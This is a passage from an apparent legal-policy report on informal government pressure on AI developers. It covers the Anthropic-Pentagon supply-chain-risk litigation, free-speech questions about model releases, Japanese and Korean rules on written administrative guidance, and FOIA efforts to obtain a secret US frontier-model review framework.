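A judge probably could not act in time to stop the conduct being challenged. Anthropic's lawyers moved quickly against the Pentagon, but Judge Lin still took 17 days to issue a temporary order, and the entire GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged conduct has ended, but they make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party. OpenAI might qualify, because it releases new models often and officials have continued to review them.

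Compensation is even less likely. The APA does not allow money damages, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Federal civil-rights law does allow such suits against state officials like Vullo. A developer that lost sales because of a federal request would probably bear the loss itself, even if the request was illegal.

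### Whether releasing a model is speech

No court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export controls that kept him from posting encryption software online. A federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, the government did not need as strong a justification.

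A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has a better claim under these cases than a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, because other researchers can study and change the published file. But the file consists mostly of billions of numbers that no human reads, which makes it less like the professor's source code. A company that only sells access publishes no code, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, or that choosing how the model behaves is an editorial decision like a newspaper's.

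Even a court that accepted one of these arguments might treat a security delay the way the judges treated the DVD program. Officials would say they were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to a hospital's network, not about the opinions it expressed, and no public evidence suggests that they disliked those opinions.

The California ruling in Anthropic's favour protected what the company said about its models, so it does not settle the question. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from EFF, a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting the company, describes the Pentagon as penalising Anthropic for telling the military that it would not allow mass surveillance.

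Requests about a chatbot's answers raise free-speech questions much more directly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be breaking the state's law on deceptive business practices.

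Each of the four factors would help the companies in a suit over those letters. The tone was accusatory, Bailey could sue companies under the law at issue, he cited that law in the letters, and any company would have seen the risk of an investigation. He was also objecting to an opinion on a political question. The companies could sue a state official for a court order stopping him, and the letters would prove what he had asked for.

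But a court might decide that a chatbot's answers are not speech at all. In a 2025 case over a teenager's death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at that stage. The companies would probably reply that Bailey was objecting to their own choices in training the chatbots, and that users have a right to read the answers.

### Punishment for refusing: Anthropic and the Pentagon

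The courts have had one full test of what happens when an AI developer refuses the government, and it began with a request the Pentagon made as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million for the use of its Claude models. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

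At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

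On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's post about contractors followed. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under each law go to a different court.

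#### The California ruling

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

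Much of the evidence on motive came from Hegseth and Trump's own posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology a day after Amodei's public statement. The formal justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

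The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that the record contradicted this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. No official had called it a supply-chain risk before the press reported the dispute. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The government also conceded that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, although Michael had earlier warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation.

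Courts normally give the government more freedom in dealing with its own contractors than with the general public. Lin held that this more lenient standard did not apply to the Pentagon, because ordering other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that she would have reached the same result even if it had applied.

The judge had more to examine because the designation required a formal procedure. The law requires a written finding that milder measures would not work, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered. Hegseth asserted that there were no milder measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon rules also assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

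Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, report that Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered final judgment for Anthropic and cancelled the designation. The court left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. Under the ruling, the government may lawfully stop buying from a supplier that refuses a request, but officials may not add a wider punishment because the supplier explained its refusal in public.

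#### The appeals ruling in Washington

The other designation rested on a 2018 statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic put its potential losses in the billions.

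On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that constrained models could shut down during military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, according to the Associated Press story in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

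Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an ABC News report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that openly declares its limits lets the military plan around them or buy elsewhere.

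The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which was possible because the statutes differ. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the 2018 law applies to a risk from "any person". But the two courts saw the same events differently, since Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

In practice, the two courts' decisions together allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The Pentagon cannot bar those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, and other federal agencies may use the company's products.

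On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in mid-November, and no later ruling is known. If the decision stands, a developer that supplies the military risks being excluded for keeping restrictions that officials dislike, even if it can prove it meant no harm. A developer with no Pentagon business has less to fear from this statute, though officials could still use their other powers against it.

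Both cases also depended on unusually good evidence. Anthropic had an ultimatum, two public posts, a signed designation and internal records that the government had to produce. An official who punished a refusal by delaying a permit application would leave none of these, and a developer would have to prove both the motive and the punishment from the delay itself.

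## The right to a written request in Japan and Korea

Most informal requests leave much less evidence than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did. American law gives developers no general right to require officials to put a request in writing. Companies have had that right in Japan since 1994 and in Korea since 1998, and it covers informal requests, which both countries' laws call administrative guidance.

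### Why Japan legislated

Japanese ministries relied heavily on guidance in the decades after the Second World War. An official would ask firms to cut output or postpone an investment, often only by word of mouth. Firms usually agreed because the ministry often controlled licences or imports they needed.

In 1965 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal Industries refused its share of the cut. MITI had no power to order the reduction, so it used its control over coal imports to enforce the request. It threatened to limit Sumitomo's supply of coking coal, which steelmakers burn in their furnaces, to what the company needed for its assigned output. Sumitomo gave way.

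Critics complained that officials abused guidance, that most of it had no basis in a particular statute, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for it, according to *行政手続法事務取扱ガイドライン* (2024). This is the official guideline to the 1993 law, issued by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which administers the law.

The United States also pressed for change in trade talks that ended in 1990, objecting that unwritten guidance kept foreign firms out of Japanese markets. Japan promised to put its guidance in writing as far as possible and generally to make it public.

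Japan's parliament passed the Administrative Procedure Act in November 1993, and it took effect in October 1994. The Act let officials keep using guidance but set conditions on how they use it.

### What the Act requires of officials

Article 2 of Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in the government's Japanese Law Translation version, defines guidance as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" that ask specified persons to do something or refrain from it. The request must serve an administrative aim within the duties of the body making it, and it must not be a formal order (a "disposition" in the Act). The guideline also counts "requests" and "encouragement", so officials can't avoid the definition by choosing a softer word.

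The definition leaves out some of the pressure that American developers faced in 2026. A minister's speech appealing to the whole industry is not guidance, because it addresses no specified person. The guideline also excludes contracts that the government makes on equal terms with a private party, so the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude probably would not have counted as guidance.

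The Act covers the Cabinet Office and other organs that statutes place under the Cabinet. A Japanese company would therefore be less likely to get stuck on whether an office counts as an agency, a question American plaintiffs face with White House offices.

#### Refusal without punishment

Under Article 32, officials must stay within their organ's duties and remember that guidance works only through voluntary cooperation. They must not treat anyone worse for declining.

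The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) interprets disadvantage broadly. Officials break the rule if they take away a benefit the company used to receive, or impose a new burden, in order to punish it. The guideline's examples include cutting a company off from information that others still get, and deliberately discriminating against it when it applies for a permit in an unrelated matter. An AI developer would therefore have grounds to complain if officials stopped warning it about cyberattacks after it refused a request for a delay. It would still have to prove that they meant to punish it, which was also the difficulty in the American cases.

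#### Hints about official powers

Articles 34 and 35(2) deal with officials who mention a licence while asking a company for a favour. Under Article 34, if an organ cannot use its licensing power or does not intend to, its officials must not force a company to comply by pointedly reminding it that the power exists.

If an official says that the organ could use such a power, Article 35(2) requires the official to name the legal provision, state the conditions it sets, and explain why this case meets them. Under the guideline, an abstract answer is not enough, because the company must learn which of its own actions could trigger the power.

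If an export official asked a developer to hold back a model and added that the ministry could require a licence, under the Japanese rule the official would have to explain why the model qualifies for control. Anthropic received no such explanation with the June order, even though the order was a formal act.

The two articles cover only powers to grant permissions and powers based on permissions, such as inspecting or suspending a licence holder. A hint that a developer could lose a government contract or face a competition inquiry appears to fall outside them. Article 32 would still bar officials from carrying out such a threat to punish a refusal.

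#### The document

Article 35(1) requires officials to tell the recipient the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If they give the guidance orally and the recipient asks for a document, Article 35(3) requires them to provide this information in writing, along with anything Article 35(2) required them to explain.

A 1994 notice to all ministries, reprinted in the guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), defines the "responsible" person as the one who decided to give the guidance. The document should state that person's specific post, so a company that hears from a junior official can learn whose decision it was. The guideline treats any deadline as part of the content, so the document should also record how long the request lasts. Officials must deliver the document as soon as they can.

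If officials had written a sentence stating what they were requesting, OpenAI would have known whether they had to approve its preview users, and both developers would have known what the White House wanted regarding British testers. The public would still not have known, because Article 35 entitles only the recipient to the document.

The document need not contain evidence. Officials could write that the purpose of a delay is to prevent cyberattacks and name the person responsible without describing the flaw that worried them. Anthropic wanted to know the facts behind the jailbreak claim, but the document might have given it only the official reason.

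#### Requests to many companies

Article 36 applies when officials plan to give the same guidance to several parties that meet certain conditions. They must write common guidelines in advance, as far as the case allows, and publish them unless publication would specially hinder their work. The 1994 notice lists what the guidelines should cover:

- the purpose of the guidance
- the range of parties or activities it applies to
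- what officials will ask those parties to do or not do
- who is responsible

Guidelines of this kind also normally go through 30 days of public comment. Officials can skip the comment period in an emergency, and it does not apply to guidelines they do not make public.

The notice prevents ministries from avoiding these rules by going through an industry association. A ministry that asks an association to instruct its members is giving guidance to the association, which can demand that guidance in writing. If the message amounts to a guideline for the member companies, the ministry must publish it.

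The American framework for reviewing covered frontier models resembles what Article 36 describes, since it sets common terms for requests to any developer whose model passes a threshold. Under the Japanese rule, officials would have had to justify withholding the framework. They could probably have shown that publishing the classified tests would cause a special hindrance, but it would have been harder to show this for the length of a review or the name of the responsible office.

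#### Asking officials to stop

Parliament added Article 36-2 in a reform that took effect in April 2015. A company can ask an organ in writing, with reasons, to suspend guidance that does not meet the requirements of the law behind it. The organ must investigate and, if it agrees, stop the guidance or take other necessary steps.

The right covers only guidance that is meant to correct a violation of law and is based on a provision in a statute. A company that has already had a formal chance to explain itself cannot use it. The body that gave the guidance also decides the application. It has no legal duty to report the outcome, although the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications encourages it to do so in a guideline.

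Article 36-3 lets anyone who believes that a company is breaking the law ask officials to issue an order or guidance, again only where a statute provides for that order or guidance. A rival or customer harmed by a request has no matching right to ask officials to withdraw it.

### Where the right stops

#### Two phone calls

Suppose an official at Japan's Cabinet Office phones a developer and asks it to postpone a model's launch by 14 days. The request is addressed to a specific company, asks it not to do something and leaves it legally free to refuse, so it appears to be guidance, which the developer can ask to have in writing.

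Neither exception in Article 35(4) seems to help the official. One covers acts that the recipient can complete on the spot, which excludes a 14-day delay. The other covers requests that repeat what the developer already has in writing or in an electronic record, so the developer could not insist on a second document if the official had emailed the same request before calling.

If the official asks for the results of the developer's own safety tests, the request appears to fall under Article 3(1)(xiv), which excludes orders and guidance issued "for the direct purpose of collecting information necessary for the performance of duties". The developer would then have no right to a document.

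The exclusion covers the whole chapter on guidance, so the company would lose both the right to a written request and the protection of Article 32, which bans punishing refusal. Other rules might still protect a company that declined to share its results.

The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) supports this reading only in general terms. It explains that the Act excludes fields whose special character makes the common procedures unsuitable, and that this reasoning applies to guidance as well as orders. It does not explain when collecting information counts as the "direct" purpose of a request, or discuss a borderline case.

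Borderline cases would be common with AI. The exclusion probably covers a request for early access to a model for testing, because the official is mainly seeking information, but probably not a request to strengthen a safeguard, which seeks a change in behaviour. If an official made both requests in one call, the developer could presumably demand a document only for the safeguard request. Officials would then have a reason to present a delay as time needed to gather information.

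The table applies the same reading to requests like those that American officials made in 2026. No court has tested it.

| Request | Right to a document under Japan's Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a launch or limit a preview | Yes | It asks a named company to hold back |
| Share test results | No | Its direct purpose is information |
| Give officials a model to test | Probably not | Its direct purpose is probably information |
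| Withhold a model from British testers | Yes, unless officials successfully plead diplomatic harm | It asks a named company to hold back |
| Change the terms of a military contract | Probably not | The government is acting as a customer |

Much of what American officials ask for is early access and test results, so a law copied from the Japanese Act would not cover the most routine requests that developers receive.

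#### "Special hindrance"

Even where the right applies, officials can refuse to put a request in writing if doing so would cause "special hindrance to administrative affairs" ("extraordinary administrative inconvenience" in an older English translation). The body that made the request decides whether this exception applies.

The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) contains two official explanations of when officials may refuse to put guidance in writing, and they do not fit together well. Under the 1994 notice, the exception is narrow. Because a document only records what an official has already said aloud, officials may refuse only in situations such as when a document would make the content widely known and so threaten the purpose of the guidance. The guideline's own text, from 2024, gives two examples: diplomatic trouble and cases where writing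 everything down would prevent smooth coordination. Almost any official could say that talking is smoother than writing, so the second example could easily defeat the rule.

Security officials would have a reasonable argument under the narrower reading, because a leaked letter could help attackers. But they could reduce that risk by leaving technical details out of the letter, since the right covers only the request's purpose and content, the person responsible, and the legal grounds if the officials have mentioned a licensing power.

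### What Japan's Supreme Court decided

Courts set limits on official pressure before the Act existed. In the early 1970s a builder applied for confirmation that its planned apartment block in Tokyo's Shinagawa ward met building law. Neighbours objected, and the Tokyo government delayed its answer while urging the builder to reach an agreement with them. The builder negotiated for a time, then filed a formal complaint demanding a decision, and later sued for the cost of the delay.

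The Supreme Court ruled for the builder in 1985. It accepted that officials could wait while the builder was cooperating voluntarily. Once the builder had sincerely and clearly refused to cooperate any longer, further delay was unlawful, unless the refusal offended ordinary ideas of justice. Article 33 of the 1993 Act turned much of this ruling into a rule that officials must not keep pressing an applicant who has said no if this obstructs the applicant's rights.

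The 1985 ruling puts the burden on the company to refuse plainly. A developer that complains about a request but follows it could lose the argument that officials forced it. OpenAI complained publicly about the limits on GPT-5.6 but kept to them, and a court following the ruling's reasoning might well call that voluntary cooperation.

The second case came from Musashino, a city in western Tokyo. Its written guidelines asked housing developers to contribute to the cost of schools, and the city could refuse water and sewerage to those that did not comply. One builder asked the city to reduce or waive the payment. The city said no, and the builder paid about 15 million yen and later sued.

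In February 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had exceeded the limits of guidance because it had in effect compelled the payment. The city's refusal to supply water to another builder that did not comply mattered to the decision. American developers drew a similar lesson from the June order against Anthropic, but the evidence in Musashino was stronger. The city had written the sanction into the same guidelines as the request, whereas no known document links the GPT-5.6 request to export controls.

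Both rulings concerned damages for harm already done, and both involved local governments, whose guidance the 1993 Act exempts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) notes that most local governments have adopted their own ordinances.

#### When a recommendation counts as an order

The 2005 case was about whether a company can challenge a recommendation in court before suffering its consequences. A doctor wanted to open a hospital in Toyama prefecture. The governor recommended that he abandon the plan because the area already had enough hospital beds. The recommendation was not binding, so he could lawfully open the hospital anyway.

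If he ignored the recommendation, officials would almost certainly refuse to let the hospital treat patients under public health insurance. Nearly everyone in Japan relies on that insurance, so the hospital could not realistically operate without it. In July 2005 the Supreme Court therefore treated the recommendation as a disposition that he could ask a court to cancel. In October it applied the same reasoning to a recommendation to reduce the number of beds.

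Judges looked at how certain and how serious the consequence would be, much as Judge Lin looked past the form of Pete Hegseth's post about Anthropic. An AI developer could probably show that a consequence was serious more easily than that it was certain. As in the earlier hypothetical calculation, a 20% chance of a forced withdrawal can be enough to make complying rational, but it is far from certain, so the hospital case offers little help to a company facing an unpredictable government.

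Winning this argument also changes which rules apply. The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) says that "disposition" means the same in the Act as in the law on court challenges. A request that counts as a disposition is therefore not guidance, so the right to a written request does not cover it. The rules on formal orders would apply instead, and these normally require reasons and a chance to respond beforehand.

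### Korea's rules

Korea's Administrative Procedures Act, which took effect in 1998, defines guidance in almost the same way. Its four main articles on the subject are shorter than Japan's:

- **Article 48** limits guidance to the minimum needed for its purpose. Officials must not impose it unfairly against the recipient's will or punish anyone for declining.
- **Article 49** requires officials to state the purpose and content of the guidance and to identify themselves. They must put this in writing on request unless it would particularly hinder their duties.
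- **Article 50** lets the recipient submit an opinion on the content of the guidance or the way officials gave it.
- **Article 51** requires officials to publish the common content of guidance for many recipients, unless special circumstances prevent this.

Korea's right to object is wider than Japan's, because Article 50 applies to all guidance and does not require a violation or a statute behind the request. But it is weaker, because it does not oblige officials to investigate or reply. Korea also has no equivalent of Japan's Articles 34 and 35(2) on hinting at licensing powers. Japan's document must name the person responsible for the decision, whereas Korea's rule concerns the identity of the official who gives the guidance.

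The Korean Act's most important exception for AI covers national security, defence, diplomacy and unification with North Korea. The Act does not apply to these matters if following its procedures could seriously harm a major national interest. A request to delay a model with strong hacking abilities might qualify, and Articles 48 to 51 would then not apply.

Korea deals with requests for information in a separate law, the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations. If officials rely on a company's voluntary cooperation, the company may refuse in writing, by phone or in person. If it does not answer, the law generally treats its silence as refusal. Officials may explain the purpose of such an inquiry orally, so the company has a clear right to refuse but may not receive anything in writing. This law, too, has security exceptions.

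Korea's Constitutional Court has also reviewed official pressure that was not a formal order. In 1985 the finance minister told the main bank of the Kukje Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates, to break up the group and announce the plan as the bank's own. The court ruled in 1993 that the minister had acted unconstitutionally. The case shows why a private company's announcement is poor evidence of who made a decision. In 2003 the court also agreed to review the education ministry's requests that universities change their internal rules, because universities that refused could expect penalties from the ministry.

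### How often companies ask, and why they may not

In Japan, 総務省's *行政手続法の施行状況に関する調査結果* (2006) found that officials handed over only 43 documents on request in fiscal years 2002 to 2004. The ministry that administers the Act supplied 33 of them, all under telecoms law, and most ministries supplied none.

総務省's *行政手続法の施行状況に関する調査結果（概要）* (2010) counted 1,137 in fiscal 2009 alone, from nine ministries. That is about 80 times the earlier annual average, but companies did not necessarily become 80 times bolder, because the two surveys covered different offices. Both included ministry headquarters, but the first also included 34 regional offices responsible for Kagawa or Fukuoka, while the second included 14 responsible for Tokyo, where far more companies are based. One large programme could also account for much of the increase.

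Neither survey counted how often officials gave guidance orally, so nobody can work out what share of recipients asked for a document. The surveys also did not count how many of these requests officials refused, a figure that would show how widely ministries use the "special hindrance" exception.

Ministries also reported few published guidelines in these surveys, with 29 for the three earlier years and 18 for fiscal 2009. 総務省's *行政手続法の施行状況に関する調査結果* (2017) used a different measure and found that 84 guidelines on administrative guidance had gone through public comment and taken effect in fiscal 2015. It also began asking about requests under Article 36-2 to suspend guidance. The survey concluded that ministries were mostly applying the Act properly, and none of the improvements it called for concerned guidance.

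In March 2004, about ten years after the Act took effect, a Cabinet plan promised to publicise the Act among citizens and businesses and encourage them to use it, according to 総務省's *行政手続法の施行及び運用に関する行政評価・監視結果に基づく勧告* (2004).

Lack of awareness is probably only part of the explanation, because companies often stay silent even when officials formally invite them to respond. In fiscal 2004, officials sent 3,092 notices offering recipients a chance to explain before penalties such as a suspension of business. In 2,336 cases, about 76%, the recipient submitted nothing. The share in fiscal 2009 was about 61%. Some recipients presumably had no defence, so the figures don't measure fear, but they do suggest that a procedural right will often go unused if the recipient has to take the first step.

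A company that deals with the same ministry every month also has reasons to avoid asking for guidance in writing. Asking may look like preparation for a lawsuit. The document could commit the company as well as the official, because the company could no longer say that it misunderstood. A firm that benefits from an informal arrangement may not want a record that its rivals could obtain.

The law does little to reduce the first risk. Article 32 of the Japanese Act and Article 48 of the Korean Act forbid officials to punish a company for not following guidance, but neither expressly forbids punishing a company for requesting the guidance in writing. The Japanese Act also sets no penalty for an official who wrongly refuses to provide the document.

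If officials had to put every request in writing, recipients would not have to ask for a written version, which may arouse suspicion. The 1994 notice in the guideline from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains why Japan did not go that far. Officials give guidance in so many fields and forms that the drafters thought a universal duty would be impractical. To keep administration efficient, they required officials to put guidance in writing only when the recipient asks. That reasoning is weaker for AI, where officials approach a few companies about a few models each year, than for a ministry that gives thousands of minor pieces of advice.

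Even without a statute, an American developer can email an official its own summary of a call, which would record the date and the company's understanding at the time. The official could ignore the email, but a Japanese official would have to reply with the purpose and content of the government's request and the post responsible for it.

### Japan's requests to AI companies

Japan passed its first general law on AI, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. It relies on cooperation and sets no penalties for AI companies. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government must gather information, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds.

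The word "must" in Article 7 is hard to reconcile with the 1993 Act, under which guidance depends on voluntary cooperation. The AI law sets no procedure of its own for guidance, so the general rules should still apply, including the ban on punishing refusal. But a company that receives a request under Article 16 might reasonably wonder whether declining would breach Article 7. Officials could make clear in a written request that the company is free to refuse, but Article 35 does not require them to do so.

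Article 16 also combines activities that the 1993 Act treats differently. If officials ask a developer how its model produced a harmful answer, they are collecting information, and the developer probably can't demand the request in writing. If they then ask the developer to change the model, it can demand that request in writing.

#### OpenAI and Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions. Users soon produced clips that closely resembled characters from Japanese anime and games. In October Minoru Kiuchi, the minister then responsible for intellectual property and AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. Digital minister Masaaki Taira said he hoped the company would act voluntarily, but raised the possibility of measures under the AI Promotion Act if it did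 not.

The request named a company and sought a change in its conduct, so it fits the definition of guidance. Taira's remark would probably not have triggered Article 35(2), because Japan does not require a licence to offer a video generator and the AI Promotion Act gives officials no licence to revoke. The measures available under Article 16 were mostly further guidance.

The effect of the request is hard to judge. Sam Altman had already said on 3 October that rights holders would get more control over the use of their characters. Japanese publishers and animation studios also had their own complaints and could threaten to sue, which the Cabinet Office could not do on their behalf.

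#### X and Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, discussed the request publicly on 16 January and said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if X did not act.

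X could have demanded a document if officials had made the request only orally. Article 36-2 would probably not have let X ask for a suspension. Some of the images may well have been illegal, but X would also have had to show that officials were relying on a statutory provision for correcting that violation and had failed to meet its requirements. Article 16 of the AI law gives officials a general task of offering guidance and sets almost no conditions they could fail to meet.

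Ministers disclosed both requests, so the public knew which company the government had approached and roughly what it wanted. The 1993 Act requires officials to publish guidelines that apply to many recipients (Article 36), but it does not require them to announce a request to one company. Ministers had political reasons to disclose these requests, because anime is a popular national industry and the images on X had caused widespread anger. They would gain no such political benefit from disclosing a request to delay an unreleased model for security reasons.

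## Telling the public that a request was made

Japanese ministers announced their requests to OpenAI and X. The US government is not known to have announced any of its 2026 requests to hold back a model. Americans learned of them from anonymous officials, leaked memos and the developers' own posts, and attempts to get the underlying documents have mostly failed.

### What leaks and company posts leave out

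Reporters broke the news of the April objection to a wider release of Mythos, the request over GPT-5.6 and the request to withhold models from Britain's testers. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-5.6 request when its limited preview began, but its post did not name an official, quote the request or give the conditions for ending it. Sam Altman gave a more specific account in a memo, writing that officials would approve each customer, but the memo became public only because someone leaked it.

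Leaks and posts also give a skewed sample of requests. OpenAI had to explain why most customers could not use a product it had just announced. If officials persuade a developer to drop an unannounced feature, customers don't notice and the developer doesn't have to explain. The known cases are therefore probably the ones that visibly disrupted a launch, and the public cannot tell how many others there are.

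The administration has also withdrawn notices it had already given. White House officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By July, technology companies as well as policy groups were complaining about government secrecy, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*.

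### The fight over the August framework

Officials finished the framework for reviewing covered frontier models by 1 August and decided not to publish it. Legislators and advocacy groups have tried to get it released, and a lawsuit has been filed for the same purpose.

In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In one of nine questions, they asked what legal authority officials relied on when requesting changes to a model "formally or informally", including under the threat of export controls. They also asked how officials recorded these requests to comply with federal records and freedom of information laws. An answer would have shown whether officials write informal requests down.

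The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The three developers that had commented on a draft already knew a good deal, although a White House official said "many more" firms were involved, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote in October to ask how much influence the industry had.

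The September coalition letter published by ARI shows bipartisan demand for disclosure. It was signed by Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, and by the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, among others. The signatories accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but said the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

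#### The lawsuit

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its existing records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked first for the framework's complete text.

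Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because officials apply the framework again each time a developer prepares a new model. It also argued that companies excluded from early access cannot learn why, and that courts cannot review a decision nobody can identify.

The science office quickly produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

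Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle cybersecurity clearinghouse, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information, but in a letter of 30 October the cyber director's office claimed that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying list of withheld records.

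#### What the list of withheld records revealed

In FOIA lawsuits the government normally has to supply a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld document and explains why it was withheld. This one listed three kinds of record.

| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
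| 28 messages to developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest of the messages is dated 25 June, the day Altman wrote his memo and the day before OpenAI's preview began. Officials were therefore writing to developers about trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the choice of partners.

According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes these partners as cleared for access to a model before its release, and the government said it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This seems closer to Altman's description, in which officials approved each customer, than to OpenAI's public statement that it had shared the names. But the summary does not show which developer each message concerned, and some probably concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, which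 became available again to a list of approved organisations on 26 June.

The government offered the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for both schemes. Officials wrote the draft nine days before Trump signed the final order, and it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no finished legal opinion and no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

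None of Protect Democracy's four categories clearly covered the requests themselves, such as an email asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Someone using FOIA has to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult when they are trying to find out whether the government made a request.

### What freedom-of-information law can reach

Four exemptions matter most to requests about AI models, and the October letter relied on all of them.

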